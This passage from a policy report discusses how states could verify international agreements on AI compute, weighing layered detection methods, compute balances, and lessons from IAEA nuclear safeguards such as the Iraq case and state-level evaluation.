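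Baker and colleagues rely less on any single method. They describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to cover all four tasks by itself. A balance based on sensors and an assumed MFU is central to only one layer; an employee, for example, can report a secret training run without knowing how efficiently the site used its chips.

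If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 87.5% of the time. But the layers may share weaknesses. A government that keeps a secret project small and chooses loyal staff makes both whistleblowing and interviews less effective. Baker and colleagues note that many of the technical devices still have to be built or tested.

### What Harack and colleagues consider verifiable

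Harack and colleagues conclude that countries could already verify some agreements, such as one to pool resources for an international AI project. They think rules on data center computing cannot be verified with today's arrangements, but they expect this to change within five years if governments make a serious effort. They are more pessimistic about AI-enabled weapons, because the devices move around and armed forces would not want inspectors to examine them.

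To avoid making verification look too easy, they make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that work.

The conclusion about data centers still depends on political will and on infrastructure that does not yet exist at the necessary scale. Data centers would have to produce cryptographic commitments to the data and code they processed, using either security features in the chips or new network hardware. Both sides would then check the underlying data in a neutral data center that neither could secretly control. This approach is closer to Cankaya's records of individual jobs than to a balance of totals.

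Totals still matter in their argument, because if a country's stock of compute is known, every chip-hour the verifier can explain leaves less compute for hidden work. But this reasoning fails if the country secretly makes more chips.

Harack and colleagues also ask how worried a verifier should be if a perfect system covers 80% of a country's hardware. If the country had one million chips like those at the model site, the 200,000 uncovered chips could perform 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That might be acceptable under an agreement to share safety research, but not under a ban on training above 10^26 FLOP.

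Countries sometimes accept agreements they cannot verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Countries that consider advanced AI decisive for their security would probably demand verification.

### Is the IAEA the wrong model?

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways. AI has many more uses, and most of them have nothing to do with weapons. It has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Its strategic value also rises gradually with performance, while even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's strategic position at once.

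The second difference matters most for compute accounting. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear control system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if outsiders can't get nuclear material except through its members. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers already move them across borders, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, and anyone can copy a finished model. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for technologies already in wide use, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

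An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI has no equivalent of the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programs. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium itself. The line is less sharp for countries that enrich uranium, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium, but inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. No equally simple measurement could show whether a data center's work was civil or military.

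In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) responds that critics usually reject the IAEA as a whole, citing general differences in technology, enforcement or the role of states. Krawec instead assesses 24 of the IAEA's verification tools one by one, without taking a position on whether AI needs such an agency. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI governance has nothing to learn from the IAEA, because a tool such as random sampling works the same way for chips as for cans of plutonium.

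A chip ledger can balance at every declared site while smuggled chips run somewhere else. Baker and colleagues concede part of this argument. They think it is probably impossible to keep any fixed amount of compute, or any particular AI capability, out of reach indefinitely. They believe verification should focus on the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

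### From declared plants to whole countries

The IAEA learned that balances at declared plants are not enough in 1991, when inspectors discovered after the Gulf War that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program. The IAEA (2013) acknowledged in a report to its board that its safeguards, which focused primarily on the material and facilities that states declared, had failed to detect the program. A balance can show that declared material has gone missing, but it cannot detect material that was never in the accounts.

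Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's board asked for checks that states' declarations were both correct and complete. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Baker and colleagues started from this distinction when they drew up their four tasks.

Inspectors had to look beyond the usual accounts to check whether declarations were complete. The IAEA contrasts its experience in South Africa and North Korea. South Africa cooperated closely, and the IAEA was able to assess its declaration after a long and difficult process. North Korea also cooperated at first but became less willing as problems emerged, and many inconsistencies remained between its declarations and the inspection data. Inspectors had good reason to doubt North Korea's account based on their measurements, but they could not establish what was missing without further access.

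According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), the IAEA's planners began calling the new approach "state-level" safeguards between 2002 and 2004, while Iran's undeclared activities were coming to light. The agency later extended the aim of checking completeness to every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material. Some governments objected. Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* defends the agency's legal authority against these challenges, and the IAEA published a long clarification in 2014.

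The objections point to one advantage of a balance, which is that everyone can apply the same formula to the same figures. A judgment about a whole country is harder to make consistently and easier to dispute.

According to Krawec, IAEA analysts now evaluate a country roughly once a year by comparing what the government reports, what inspectors find, and other information such as satellite images, trade data and scientific articles. Plants still submit lists of their material, and the IAEA still calculates balances from them, but these balances are one input among many.

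For AI, Krawec considers a public database of open sources the most practical of three tools examined in detail, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Krawec gives mandatory hardware inventories a low feasibility rating for now, because no international body has the power to demand them. These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would detect. News reports and job advertisements might help analysts find an undeclared data center, but they would seldom show what its chips were doing.

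Even with all this information, the IAEA often can't rule out undeclared material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's findings for 137 states that had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of these states. In 61 others, it could reach that conclusion only about declared material.

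Agreements should therefore rely only partly on a compute balance. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheater will choose the violation least likely to be detected. Suppose balances would expose secret training at a known data center 95% of the time, but searches would find a hidden data center only 30% of the time. A government that wanted to cheat would build the hidden one. Its chance of being caught would double if searches found hidden data centers 60% of the time, but would stay the same if the detection rate for balances rose to 99%.
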